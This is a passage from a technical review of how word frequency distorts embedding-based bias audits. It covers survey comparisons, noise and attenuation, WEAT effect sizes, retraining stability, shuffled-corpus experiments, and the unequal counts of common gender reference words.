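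They measured agreement with the Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks. The average correlation across all the surveys, embeddings and methods was 0.32. That is low, but it includes both good and bad methods and all the dimensions, some of which embeddings reproduce much better than others.

### Spread of opinion

A regression estimated how each choice affected the correlation. A poor embedding could lower it by up to 0.35, although none of the twelve embeddings was best on every dimension and nine were best on at least one. The formula and the reference words made little difference, except that for gender, the words on the survey's own scale gave a correlation about 0.5 lower than *he* and *she* did.

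The dimension being measured made the biggest difference to how well the embeddings matched the surveys. The embeddings reproduced links to institutions best, and evaluation and potency better than activity. Among age, race and gender, they reproduced only gender well. Most of this variation reflects how far apart people place the identities on each dimension. The embeddings did better on dimensions where the average survey answers varied more from one identity to another, with a correlation of 0.91.

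Simple statistics would produce such a pattern even if embeddings measured every dimension equally well. If an embedding score is the true belief plus a random error, its correlation with the belief is

r = σ_b / √(σ_b² + σ_e²)

where σ_b is the spread of the beliefs across words and σ_e is the spread of the errors. With beliefs spread twice as widely as the errors, r is 0.89. With beliefs spread half as widely, it is 0.45, although the errors haven't changed. Joseph and Morgan accept that a list of heavily racialised but ungendered identities might reverse the order of race and gender.

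Rare words have noisier vectors, so σ_e is larger and the correlation is lower. They may also have a smaller σ_b, because people who barely know a word have no strong beliefs about it and may put it near the middle of every scale. The correlation would then be lower for rare words even if their vectors were as good as those of common words. An auditor who compares frequency bands should therefore report the spread of the survey answers in each band.

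Whether a model passes an audit can also depend on which words are tested. Joseph and Morgan tested a version of word2vec that other researchers had altered to remove gender stereotypes. The correlation between its gender scores and people's beliefs was only 0.05 for the occupations those researchers had used, but 0.4 for Joseph and Morgan's identities.

### Scoring one belief at a time

A correlation describes a whole list of words, so it can't show whether the embedding is right about a particular one. For that, Joseph and Morgan used a ranking measure. To score the belief about the age of boys, they first found every identity that respondents clearly considered younger or older than a boy. An identity i counted as younger if

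average(boy) − standard error(boy) > average(i) + standard error(i)

and the rule for older identities is the mirror image. Accuracy is the share of these identities that the embedding puts on the correct side of *boy*. Suppose *boy* averages 0.15 on an age scale from 0 to 1, *teenager* 0.20 and *kid* 0.13, each with a standard error of 0.02. *Teenager* counts as older, because 0.18 is more than 0.17, while *kid* is too close to count. If 50 identities qualify and the embedding gets 45 right, its accuracy for this belief is 90%. Guessing would get about 50%.

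They then tried to predict the accuracy of each belief from four things:

- how much respondents disagreed with one another, measured by the standard deviation of their answers
- how far the average answer was from the median of all identities on that dimension
- the logarithm of the word's frequency
- the number of senses the word has in WordNet

The statistical model allowed each predictor to have a curved effect, and gave more weight to beliefs that involved more comparisons.

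| Survey | Identities | Beliefs ranked correctly | Variation the four predictors explain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joseph and Morgan's 17 dimensions | 57 | 74.9% | 31.8% |
| Gender of occupations | 287 | 82.1% | 34.2% |
| Personality of nationalities and occupations | 195 | 71.4% | 16.9% |
| Evaluation, potency and activity | 654 | 72.0% | 21.6% |

These percentages are optimistic. For each dimension, Joseph and Morgan used the embedding, word list and formula that had the highest correlation with the survey. Twelve embeddings and seven formulas give 84 combinations even before counting the word lists, and the highest correlation among so many will be partly due to chance. An auditor without survey data can't choose a combination this way.

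Only distance from the median predicted accuracy in all four surveys. For the most extreme beliefs, the ranking was almost perfect. On the question of what share of a group is Black, the best embedding ranked *thug* and *criminal* without error but did worse on *liberal*, which was similar in the other respects that Joseph and Morgan measured. They have no explanation for this.

The ranking measure favours extreme beliefs. If identities are spread evenly along a scale, one at the end is on average twice as far from the others as one in the middle, so the same error in its score will misorder it relative to fewer of them. The result therefore doesn't prove that the vectors of extreme words are more accurate, but it is still useful to an auditor, who can trust an embedding to separate *thug* from *doctor* more than to order two neutral occupations.

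Joseph and Morgan also conclude that embeddings do better on beliefs that people share. The evidence is less direct, because disagreement among respondents did not consistently predict how well embeddings did, and the occupation survey had no data on it. They argue instead that extreme beliefs are usually shared, since an average of "always female" is possible only if nearly everyone gives that answer. Disagreement also makes the survey less precise, especially with only about 15 answers per identity, so some of the embedding's apparent errors may be errors in the survey.

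### Why the test could have missed an effect of frequency

Joseph and Morgan chose their own set of identity words partly by how common they were. Each word had to appear in more than 2,500 of 56 million tweets or be frequent in Wikipedia. If a tweet has about ten words, the Twitter threshold is four or five occurrences per million words. A word that common would occur several hundred thousand times in the 100 billion words of news used to train the original word2vec vectors. In Sahlgren and Lenci's experiment, the embeddings' agreement with similarity ratings fell sharply for words with fewer than about 730 occurrences and differed little among more common words. So Joseph and Morgan's list probably contains no words from the range where frequency matters most.

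The three older surveys did not go through this filter, and a list of 654 identities probably includes some much rarer words. The lack of a consistent effect in these surveys is some evidence that frequency isn't a major influence on results for the words social scientists usually study, though it may still matter in some cases. Joseph and Morgan present the detailed results as plots and don't give a number for the influence of frequency in any of the surveys.

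The design also made an effect of frequency harder to find than an effect of extremity. Each identity has only one frequency but a different distance from the median on each of the 17 dimensions, so Joseph and Morgan's own survey contains more than 900 beliefs but only 56 word frequencies. They took the frequencies from a general word list, not from the text used to train each embedding. The accuracy for a common word such as *boy* also depends on the vectors of the words it is compared with, so noise in a rare word's vector lowers the accuracy for common words too.

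Frequency shift is even harder to detect this way. Suppose the more frequent a word is, the more male its score. The most common words will then rank as too male and the rarest as too female, and both will have low accuracy. A straight line fitted to accuracy against frequency might therefore be flat even if the shift is large. The curved effects in Joseph and Morgan's model could in principle reveal the problem, but comparing the signed error (embedding score minus survey score) with frequency would be a simpler check.

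### Gender and ethnicity

Agreement seems to vary a lot with the kind of belief. Joseph and Morgan report that Garg and colleagues found correlations of 0.65 for beliefs about gender but only 0.15 for beliefs about ethnicity. However, these figures match the values of r², the share of variation explained, in Garg and colleagues' paper (0.655 and 0.146), so the correlations are about 0.81 and 0.38.

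The gap is still wide, but the two tests differ in much more than the kind of belief. The gender figure comes from comparing Google News vectors with online workers' ratings of occupations. The ethnicity figure comes from comparing vectors from much older text with the adjectives that Princeton students applied to Chinese people in surveys from 1933, 1951 and 1969. When Garg and colleagues tested gender stereotypes with adjectives and historical text, r² was as low as 0.095 (a correlation of about 0.31), so beliefs about gender can agree with an embedding as poorly as beliefs about ethnicity.

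Garg and colleagues also compared the Google News vectors with employment statistics instead of beliefs, using the same vectors for every group. The scores of occupations explained 50% of the variation in women's share of the workforce, 28% for Hispanic workers and 6.5% for Asian workers. These results may differ partly because women's share varies enormously between occupations. Word frequency may also contribute, because the study represented women with words such as *she* and ethnic groups with last names, which are far less common. Garg and colleagues chose to study stereotypes of Chinese people partly because the historical text contained enough data on Chinese names. Because the comparisons differ in several ways, they can't show how much of the gap is due to frequency.

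### Scores from human word associations

Surveys cover at most a few hundred kinds of people. Du, Wu and Lan (2019), in *Exploring Human Gender Stereotypes with Word Association Test*, obtained human-based gender scores for about 12,000 words from a free-association study with more than 80,000 participants. They linked two words if people had given one in response to the other, and then spread gender through this network from ten pairs such as *he* and *she* or *father* and *mother*. At each step, every word receives gender from its neighbours:

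P_new = αTP + (1 − α)P₀

P holds a masculine amount and a feminine amount for each word. P₀ holds the starting values: (1, 0) for *father*, (0, 1) for *mother* and (0, 0) for a word outside the ten pairs. T holds the strength of the links, adjusted for how many links each word has. α is 0.99, so most of a word's gender comes from its neighbours. The numbers settle after many steps. The final score simplifies to the masculine amount minus the feminine amount.

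These scores correlated at 0.66 with online workers' ratings of occupations, compared with 0.57 for word2vec vectors that Du and colleagues trained on Wikipedia. The two methods correlated about equally well with the actual share of women in each occupation (0.58 and 0.58 to 0.59). Human associations therefore seem to contain information about stereotypes that word2vec misses, at least for occupations.

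Across 11,311 words, the association scores and the embedding scores had a correlation of only 0.35 to 0.38. Du and colleagues had removed a set of explicitly gendered words from the list, and most ordinary words have little gender to measure. The scores therefore vary little, which lowers the correlation, so the low figure should not be blamed on rare words. Du and colleagues did not compare common words with rare ones, although their list is large enough to do so.

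Such a comparison would need care because word frequency also affects human associations. People tend to respond with common words. The best-connected 2% of words in the human association network occur an average of about 298,000 times in Wikipedia, compared with about 13,000 and 3,400 for the top 2% in two networks that Du and colleagues built from word2vec similarities. A rare word's score is based on fewer human responses, so poor agreement might come from the human data as much as from the embedding.

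Garg and colleagues used the same workers' ratings to calculate their figure of 0.81, which is much higher than the 0.57 that Du and colleagues measured for word2vec. Google News is a far larger text collection than Wikipedia, so each occupation occurred more often, which may have raised the figure. But Garg and colleagues also used only the occupations for which they had employment statistics, and news articles contain different information about people than encyclopaedia articles do.

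### Public figures and language models

One study of a language model did find better agreement for more popular public figures. Cao and Kosinski (2024), in *Large language models know how the personality of public figures is perceived*, had 600 people rate the likability and personality of famous people such as David Bowie and Margaret Thatcher. They trained a regression to predict the ratings from the GPT-3 vector of each person's name and tested it only on names left out of its training data. The predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.70 to 0.80, or 0.78 to 0.88 after a correction for unreliability in the ratings.

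Predictions were slightly better for figures whose Wikipedia pages had more views. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of page views was 0.16, so popularity explains less than 3% of the variation in accuracy. With 226 figures, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.03 to 0.29. Cao and Kosinski had no counts of how often each figure appeared in GPT-3's training text, but they presume that the more popular figures appeared more often.

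The true effect of frequency could be larger than the study found, because nearly everyone in it was famous. Cao and Kosinski began with the 300 most popular figures from a list of more than 11,000 and dropped the 74 whom fewer than ten raters recognised. The effect could also be smaller, because raters could skip people they didn't know. The most popular figures therefore probably received more ratings, and an average of more ratings is easier to predict. Cao and Kosinski's regression learned from human ratings which parts of the vectors to use. A WEAT has no such training and uses all the numbers in a vector, including any that frequency distorts. The high accuracy in this study shows that GPT-3's vectors contain information about people's beliefs, but a plain cosine may not recover it.

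Later models can rate people's personalities directly. Cao and Kosinski's *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities* (2024) reports that ChatGPT-4's ratings of 226 public figures correlated with human ratings at 0.76 to 0.87, although the model wasn't trained on the task. This result doesn't support cosine-based tests, because the model's answers don't depend on cosines between word vectors.

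*Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?* (Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compared embedding scores with participants' perceptions of how texts portrayed ethnic groups. The two agreed across the experimental conditions, which supports using embeddings to measure what a text conveys. But the study did not compare common words with rare ones. *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* identifies the role of frequency as a question for future research.

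The evidence is clearer that word frequency shifts the results of a related bias test, in which a language model completes a sentence with either a stereotypical or a non-stereotypical word. *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023) reports that models favored the stereotypical word even when the sentence was about a control group instead of the stereotyped one. The more common the stereotypical word was in Google Books relative to its alternative, the more strongly models tended to favor it, with correlations of 0.41 for gender, 0.36 for race and 0.28 for professions. Some words may be common because they express stereotypes, which could explain part of this pattern, but a model that favors common words would also produce it.

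### Keeping the beliefs the same

Joseph and Morgan's regression comes closest to directly testing whether word frequency affects how well embeddings match people's beliefs, but it can't distinguish a small effect from none. A larger survey with more rare words would help, though people's beliefs about rare and common words would still differ in how extreme, widely shared and varied they are.

Researchers could avoid this problem by varying how often the same words appear in the training text. They could use a survey about common occupations, delete a random nine tenths of the sentences that mention those occupations, and retrain the embedding. The survey answers would stay the same, so any drop in the embedding's agreement with them would have to come from the training text. Repeating this with different random deletions would also separate noise from frequency shift, because only noise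 varies from run to run.

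## Why frequency changes the accuracy and the size of a score

Rare words get less accurate scores because their vectors are based on few co-occurrences, and small counts depend largely on chance. Frequency also changes the size of a score because embedding methods position words partly by how common they are, regardless of meaning. Training on more text reduces the random error, but frequency can still shift scores in a corpus of more than a billion words.

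### Few occurrences and uncertain counts

If a name and the word *honest* occur near each other 9 times in an average sample of text, the count varies between samples with a standard deviation of about √9 = 3, or 33% of the average. For a name a hundred times as common, the average is 900 and the standard deviation is 30, or about 3%. The relative error of a count n is roughly 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as much text.

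This rule assumes that co-occurrences are independent. In real text, a rare name often occurs many times in one article and almost nowhere else. Nine co-occurrences may then be closer to one piece of evidence than to nine, and the error is larger than 33%.

A rare word's vector also gets fewer updates during training, so part of its position may be left over from its random starting point. Extra passes through the text help with this. Hellrich and Hahn (2016), in *Bad Company*, trained skip-gram three times on English fiction from 1900–1904. Only 11% of words had the same nearest neighbour in all three embeddings after one pass, but 40% did after ten. However, extra passes only repeat the same sentences, so they can't make up for a sample in which the name happened to occur near *honest* 5 times instead of 9.

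Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, worked out how uncertain each GloVe vector is. GloVe chooses a word's vector so that its dot products with the vectors of its neighbours, plus some constants, reproduce the logarithms of the co-occurrence counts. With the neighbours' vectors held fixed, this is a weighted regression, and the uncertainty of the vector for word i is

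Σᵢ = σᵢ² × (sum of f(Xᵢⱼ) vⱼvⱼᵀ over the neighbours j)⁻¹

Here Xᵢⱼ is the number of times words i and j occur together, vⱼ is the neighbour's vector, and σᵢ² measures how badly the finished vector reproduces the counts. The weight f is 1 for counts of 100 or more, 0.16 for a count of 9, and 0.03 for a count of 1. Each additional neighbour makes the sum larger, which makes its inverse, the uncertainty, smaller. In a corpus of twentieth-century American English, the uncertainty fell smoothly as word frequency rose. For example, the positions of *she* and *large* were more certain than those of *illumination* and *rigs*. With vectors of 300 numbers, the formula is valid only for words with more than 300 different neighbours, because other words have too few counts to estimate the numbers.

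The formula doesn't account for the chance that the corpus could have contained different documents. Vallebueno and colleagues point out that if a word is very common in only a few documents, its score can change a lot when those documents are left out, even if the formula gives it a small error. This could easily happen with the name of a person who was briefly in the news.

### Noise lowers the correlation with human ratings

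Some of the low agreement on rare words may come from the human side, because raters may know these words less well. The two sources of error combine in a standard formula from psychology, known as attenuation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the embedding × reliability of the ratings)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that isn't random error. It is also the expected correlation between two independent repetitions of the same measurement. The true r is the correlation the scores and ratings would have if neither contained random error.

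Suppose the true r is 0.8 for common and rare words alike. If the embedding and the ratings both have a reliability of 0.9 for common words, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.72. If the reliability for rare words is 0.4 for the embedding and 0.7 for the ratings, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.4 × 0.7), or about 0.42. The embedding appears to match people's judgements much less well for rare words, even though the true correlation is the same. Most of the drop here comes from the embedding's lower reliability. Raising the reliability of the ratings to 0.9 would increase the rare-word correlation only to 0.48, while raising the embedding's to 0.9 would increase it to 0.63.

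An auditor can estimate the reliability of the embedding's scores by training on two separate samples of text and correlating the results, and the reliability of the ratings by splitting the raters into two groups and correlating their averages. Using half the text or half the raters will give a somewhat lower reliability than using the whole. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities then gives an estimate of the true r. If this estimate is similar for common and rare words, noise is enough to explain the difference in agreement.

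The correction works only for random errors. A shift caused by word frequency appears in both embeddings, so the calculation counts it as part of the reliable measurement.

### Noise shrinks WEAT's d

Noise in the target words' vectors doesn't change the average gap between two groups of names, but it increases the spread of the scores, by which the WEAT divides. For two groups of equal size, the spread of all the scores together is

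√(within-group spread² + noise² + (gap / 2)²)

The last term is included because each group's average lies half the gap away from the overall average. If the gap is 0.06 and the within-group spread is 0.04, the overall spread without noise is √(0.0016 + 0.0009) = 0.05, and d is 0.06 / 0.05 = 1.2. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 raises the overall spread to about 0.094 and lowers d to about 0.64. If only one group consists of rare names with this much noise, d is about 0.79.

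The association between the names and the reference words is equally strong in all three cases, so a smaller d for rare names doesn't show that the writers held weaker stereotypes about them.

Adding more names of the same kind makes the estimate of the gap more precise but doesn't restore d. With eight names in each group, the noise gives the gap a standard error of 0.04, so about one text sample in fifteen would reverse the gap's sign. With 32 names in each group, the standard error is 0.02 and a reversal is very unlikely, but d still averages about 0.64. More names also do little to reduce the effect of noise in the reference words, because every name's score depends on the same few reference vectors.

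### What changes when an embedding is retrained

Retraining an embedding shows how much of a score is due to chance, but retraining on the same text with new random starting values captures only the randomness of the method. Retraining on a new sample of text also captures the uncertainty of the counts.

Embeddings can agree much less when they are trained on different samples of text. In *An Assessment of Experimental Protocols for Tracing Changes in Word Semantics* (Hellrich and Hahn, 2016), three skip-gram embeddings trained on the same sample of ten million five-word sequences agreed on the nearest neighbour of 45% of words. Three embeddings trained on different samples of that size agreed on only 9%. Part of this drop comes from words too rare to appear in all three samples, which counted as disagreements.

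Hellrich, Kampe and Hahn (2019), in *The Influence of Down-Sampling Strategies on SVD Word Embedding Stability*, avoided this problem by testing only the 1,000 most frequent words. They trained ten embeddings per method, either on the same text or on randomly redrawn documents, and compared each word's ten nearest neighbours. Their measure divides the number of neighbours that appear in all ten lists by the number that appear in at least one. It is strict because a neighbour missing from even one list does not count as shared.

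| Method | 28 million words, same text | 28 million words, redrawn | Wikipedia, same text | Wikipedia, redrawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skip-gram | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| GloVe | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Weighted SVD | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Weighted SVD compresses a table of PMI values without using random numbers, so it gives the same result every time it runs on the same text. But its neighbours change about as much as GloVe's when the documents in the small corpus change. An auditor who judged it by repeated runs on one text would wrongly conclude that its scores contain no noise. *Word Embeddings*, a 2020 study of stability, similarly warns that replacing random steps with fixed ones gives a "false sense of reliability". It recommends reporting the mean and variance of results over at least five runs.

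Resampling the documents in a 1.7-billion-word Wikipedia corpus made no difference to skip-gram, even though each resample contained only about two thirds of the documents. For very common words in a large corpus, the remaining variation seems to come mostly from the method rather than the text.

Bias scores are steadier than nearest neighbours, whose order can change with a tiny movement of the vectors when many words are almost equally close. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained 32 embeddings with different random starting values on each of three corpora. They scored words against 23 gender pairs, such as *father* and *mother*, and compared the variation between runs with the variation between pairs. Most words had acceptable reliability, above 0.6. For skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia articles, reliability was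 below 0.5 for only 0.01% of the 10,000 common words they tested and 0.1% of the full vocabulary. Each corpus stayed the same between runs, so these results don't include the uncertainty of the counts, which is probably the larger problem for rare words. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) notes that BERT's gender scores have been much less consistent across random starting values than those of static embeddings.

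A WEAT result can vary noticeably even when the training text stays the same. Borah, Barman and Awekar (2021), in *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?*, trained each of three methods three times on about 46 million words of Wikipedia. With word2vec, d ranged from 0.25 to 0.49 for mathematics and arts, and from −0.04 to 0.06 for young and old people's names. With GloVe, d for young and old people's names ranged from 0.87 to 1.16. FastText was the steadiest, with d varying by 0.03 or less in each of the eight tests. Its results aren't necessarily correct, though, since it gave about −0.94 for mental and physical disease while GloVe gave about 1.4.

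### Are medium-frequency words the least stable?

Several studies found that stability rises less regularly with frequency than it would if noise depended only on the number of occurrences. Hellrich and Hahn found lower reliability for English words in the middle of the frequency range than for German words in the same range. They suggest that these English words have fewer rare neighbours and so lack the specific contexts that would fix their positions. The difference may be peculiar to their English text. They also ranked words by percentile, and because most words in any vocabulary are rare, a word in the middle of the ranking can be rare by ordinary standards.

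Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, found that word2vec's stability rose with frequency on average, but that some medium-frequency words kept nearly all their nearest neighbours from run to run while others kept almost none. Even words with 100 to 200 occurrences were often unstable. Borah and colleagues found the same average rise, but with wide variation in every frequency band. They also cite Pierrejean and Tanguy, who found medium-frequency words to be more stable than either rare or very common ones. The studies used different texts, methods and definitions of "medium", so there is no good reason to expect stability to dip at any particular frequency. An auditor should check the stability of each word on the list instead of relying on its frequency alone.

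Wendlandt and colleagues conclude that frequency is not a major factor in stability. In their regression, frequency alone explained less than 1% of the variation, and removing it from the full model did not change the fit. But the regression included only 2,521 words that occurred in all seven of their text collections. Some of the collections were very small, so this requirement excluded most rare words. Many of the comparisons were also between different methods or kinds of text, and those differences could easily hide an effect of frequency. The regression is therefore weak evidence that rare names have reliable vectors. In a separate test, word2vec's cosines matched human similarity ratings slightly better for more stable words, as one would expect if noise lowers agreement.

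### The shuffled-corpus test

Noise can't explain why the average cosine changes with frequency. Valentini and colleagues trained skip-gram, GloVe and FastText on 1.2 billion words of Wikipedia and sorted the vocabulary into frequency bands. For every combination of bands, they averaged the cosines of 500 random word pairs. In all three embeddings, the average was highest when both words were very frequent. In GloVe, words of similar frequency also had moderate to high cosines, whether they were common or rare, while pairs such as a word with a million occurrences and one with a hundred had low cosines.

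This pattern might arise because common words are, on average, closer in meaning than rare ones. To test this, Valentini and colleagues shuffled all the words of Wikipedia and retrained the embeddings. Each word kept its frequency but lost its contexts, so *doctor* was no more likely to occur near *hospital* than near any other equally common word. If cosines depended only on meaning, their average would now be the same for every combination of frequency bands.

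In all three embeddings trained on the shuffled text, words with about 10,000 occurrences or more had high cosines with one another. Cosines were lower for other combinations of frequencies, in a pattern that differed by method. Four more random shuffles gave the same qualitative result, as did measuring straight-line distance instead of the cosine. The methods therefore produce a frequency pattern even when the text contains no meaning for them to learn. BERT shows the opposite pattern on ordinary text, with lower cosines for frequent words.

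The choice of training settings doesn't remove the effect. Valentini and colleagues tried 78 combinations on the shuffled text: 6 for GloVe and 36 each for skip-gram and FastText. They varied the number of neighbouring words that count as context and whether the final vector includes the one a word has as a neighbour. For skip-gram and FastText, they also varied the number of random words per update and how the program draws them. For each combination, they measured how far the averages for the different pairs of bands departed from the overall average:

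RMSE = √(mean of (average cosine in a pair of bands − overall average)²)

If four such averages are 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, the overall average is 0.15 and the RMSE is about 0.09. If frequency had no effect, the RMSE would be close to 0. As a control, the researchers reassigned the cosines to the word pairs at random, which brought the RMSE down to low values. The real RMSE was clearly higher in all 78 settings, and no setting consistently raised or lowered it for the cosine.

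The shuffled-corpus test shows that frequency alone can shift cosines, but not how large the shift is in normal text. Words in shuffled text differ almost only in frequency, while real associations also shape the vectors in normal text. An auditor therefore can't correct a score by subtracting the corresponding cosine measured in a shuffled corpus.

### How frequency gets into the vectors

Valentini and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most, to locate the frequency pattern. They took 100 words from each frequency band, scaled the vectors to the same length, and plotted the centre of each band along the top two directions. The centres were arranged by frequency even for normal Wikipedia, and more clearly so for the shuffled version. Because the vectors had equal lengths, the pattern must lie in their directions.

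The pattern develops during training. After skip-gram's first pass through the shuffled text, rare words had relatively high cosines with one another. Valentini and colleagues suggest that their vectors had hardly moved from their starting positions. But random vectors of 300 numbers normally have cosines near 0, so the first updates probably also moved the rare words in a common direction. With further passes, the common words drew together because they have almost the same mixture of neighbours in shuffled text, so the updates push their vectors the same way. The rare words spread out because each has only a few random neighbours, which differ from one rare word to another.

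A simplified calculation shows what this does to a bias test. Suppose frequency affects only one direction, and every vector has length 1. If fₓ and f_y are the positions of two words along that direction, then

cos(x, y) = fₓ × f_y + the contribution of all other directions

If common words have positions around 0.3 and rare words around −0.3, frequency adds 0.09 to the cosine of two common or two rare words and subtracts 0.09 from the cosine of a mixed pair. This resembles GloVe's pattern. If rare words are instead scattered around 0, only pairs of common words get a higher cosine, which is closer to skip-gram's pattern.

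In a WEAT, the formula has to be averaged over the target words X and Y and the reference words A and B. With F for the average position of each set, frequency changes the gap between the two groups of targets by

(F_X − F_Y) × (F_A − F_B)

With target averages of 0.4 and 0.1 and reference averages of 0.3 and 0.1, the change is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. That is as large as the entire gap in the earlier example, and it could appear without any difference in what the writers believed. The change disappears if either the two target sets or the two reference sets have the same average position. Real embeddings are more complicated, since frequency affects at least two directions and words of equal frequency don't all have the same position. But the calculation explains why a frequency difference between the reference words can matter so much. When Valentini and colleagues changed the frequency of *he*,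 some gender scores reversed.

### Good agreement within a band can hide a shift

An embedding can rank word pairs perfectly within each frequency band and still misjudge pairs from different bands. Consider three pairs of common words and three pairs of rare words:

| Pair | Human rating | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common 1 | 9 | 0.60 |
| Common 2 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Common 3 | 3 | 0.40 |
| Rare 1 | 8 | 0.35 |
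| Rare 2 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Rare 3 | 2 | 0.15 |

Within each band, the cosines are in the same order as the ratings, so Spearman's ρ is 1. But a common pair that people rate 3 has a higher cosine than a rare pair that they rate 8. A test that compares common names with rare ones depends on such comparisons, and neither within-band correlation reveals the problem.

Combining all six pairs lowers ρ to 0.71, which reveals the shift. However, most rating sets contain few rare words, so even the combined correlation may look good. If 5 of 100 pairs are rare and the shift moves each down 50 places in an otherwise perfect ranking, ρ falls only to about 0.92.

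## Choosing gender words when their counts differ

If the male reference words in a gender test are more common in the training text than the female ones, GloVe and skip-gram tend to give common words a more male score than their meaning warrants. Common words may also lean male because of how people write about men and women, but nobody seems to have measured how much each cause contributes. An auditor can reduce the effect of unequal counts by choosing female and male words with similar counts. Leaving out the pronouns removes most of the imbalance in the usual list.

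### Counts of the usual gender words

Many gender tests use the eight female and eight male words from Caliskan and colleagues (2017). In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2022), Valentini, Rosati and colleagues counted these words in the 2021 English Wikipedia.

| Female word | Count | Male word | Count | Male count ÷ female count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
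| she | 3,517,570 | he | 11,815,189 | 3.4 |
| her | 3,720,408 | his | 9,603,118 | 2.6 |
| hers | 5,706 | him | 1,811,552 | 317 |
| woman | 236,954 | man | 443,881 | 1.9 |
| daughter | 294,043 | son | 541,828 | 1.8 |
| sister | 179,511 | brother | 287,544 | 1.6 |
| girl | 141,616 | boy | 124,326 | 0.9 |
| female | 282,159 | male | 181,471 | 0.6 |

(*Her* corresponds to both *him* and *his*, so the pairing of the pronouns is partly arbitrary.)

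*Hers* and *she* have equal weight in the score. The effects of frequency seem to follow the logarithm of the count more than the count itself, so the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is a reasonable way to compare the two sets. The mean is about 870,000 for the male words and 280,000 for the female words, a ratio of 3.1. *Hers* is so rare that its pairing with *him*, rather than the pairing of *he* and *she*, accounts for most of the gap in the logarithms, nearly two thirds. Without *hers* and *him*, the ratio falls to 1.6.

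### Common words score as male

Valentini and colleagues first scored how male or female the words leaned in two public embeddings, GloVe (trained on Wikipedia and news) and word2vec's skip-gram (trained on Google News). They grouped the words by frequency and divided each group's average score by the spread of its scores. In GloVe, roughly the 3,200 most frequent words leaned strongly male on average, while less frequent words leaned female, with medium to large effects. In skip-gram, the 100 most frequent words leaned clearly male and the less frequent ones slightly female. Embeddings the researchers trained on Wikipedia gave broadly the same results for frequent words.

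This pattern could be real if people simply use common words more often when they write about men. To check, Valentini and colleagues trained the embeddings on five shuffled copies of Wikipedia and averaged each word's five scores. The scores still became more male as frequency rose in both GloVe and skip-gram, with large effects from about 10,000 occurrences upwards. Rare words still leaned female in GloVe, and slightly male in skip-gram. (An alternative score based on PMI showed no clear trend with frequency.)

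The simplified calculation with a single frequency direction predicts most of this. Frequency changes the gender score of a word w by

f_w × (F_female − F_male)

where f_w is the word's position along that direction and the two F's are the average positions of the reference words. Suppose the female words average 0.2 and the male words 0.3. A common word at 0.3 then shifts by 0.3 × (−0.1) = −0.03, towards male. A rare word at −0.3 shifts by 0.03 towards female, as in GloVe, and a rare word at 0 doesn't shift at all, which is closer to skip-gram.

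The effects in shuffled text look large partly because of how Valentini and colleagues calculated them. They divided each shift by the spread of the scores, which is narrow in shuffled text because there are no real gender differences to widen it and because averaging five runs removes some of the noise. Even a small shift therefore looks large. They conclude that the link with frequency comes from the measure and not from the text, but the shuffling doesn't show whether the text adds to it.

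### Making *he* rare

If unequal counts cause the shift, changing the counts should change the scores. Valentini and colleagues tested this in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* with *she* and *he* as the only reference words. They deleted random sentences containing *he* to reduce its count from about 11.7 million to 1 million, 100,000 and 10,000, and retrained the embeddings each time. The count of *she* also fell slightly, because some deleted sentences contained both words. Random deletion doesn't change the typical contexts of *he*, so a score that measured only meaning would change only by chance.

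They rescored 4,384 words from the Glasgow Norms, and the three methods responded differently:

- In GloVe, words with more than 100,000 occurrences became more female as *he* became rarer, and words with fewer than 10,000 became more male.
- In skip-gram, only the most frequent words became more female. The rest hardly changed.
- In FastText, words of every frequency became more female, and when *he* was rare enough, every word had a female score.

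FastText's shift is the easiest to notice, since an auditor who checks the average score of the whole vocabulary will see that everything looks female. It also cancels in a WEAT if it is about equal for all target words, whereas GloVe's shift can change the order of individual words. Once *he* was rare enough, *war* and *battle*, which people rate as male, scored as more female than *hostess*. *Lioness* could score as more male than *wrestler*. The effect was the same for words gendered by definition, such as *daughter* and *grandpa*, as for words gendered only by stereotype, such as *beauty*.

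These reversals are partly due to extreme counts. When *he* occurs 1 million times, *she* is about 3.4 times as common, roughly the reverse of the ratio in the real Wikipedia. When *he* occurs 10,000 times, *she* is about 330 times as common. Pronouns would rarely be that unequal in a real corpus, though the names or ethnic labels in an audit might be.

Valentini and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, deleting sentences with *she*. GloVe again drew frequent words towards the more common pronoun, now *he*, and skip-gram's frequent words behaved as before. FastText didn't mirror its earlier result, and they have no explanation for this.

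Ethnicity and affluence scores changed in much the same way as the gender scores in each frequency band, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers rescored 4,641 words for ethnicity, using *African* and *European*, and 4,617 for affluence, using *rich* (about 89,000 occurrences) and *poor* (about 162,000). In each case they brought the second word's count to 1 million, 100,000 and 10,000. Where they needed more occurrences, they copied sentences at random, which added no new contexts.

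### A masculine default?

Other researchers have found the same male lean and treated it as a fact about language. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, scored the most frequent words in GloVe and FastText vectors trained on web text, using the same 16 gender words. They reported the results for the top 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 words. Subtracting each range from the next gives separate frequency bands:

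| Frequency rank | Male-leaning words, GloVe | Male-leaning words, FastText |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–100 | 93% | 83% |
| 101–1,000 | 76% | 63% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 64% | 57% |
| 10,001–100,000 | 54% | 56% |

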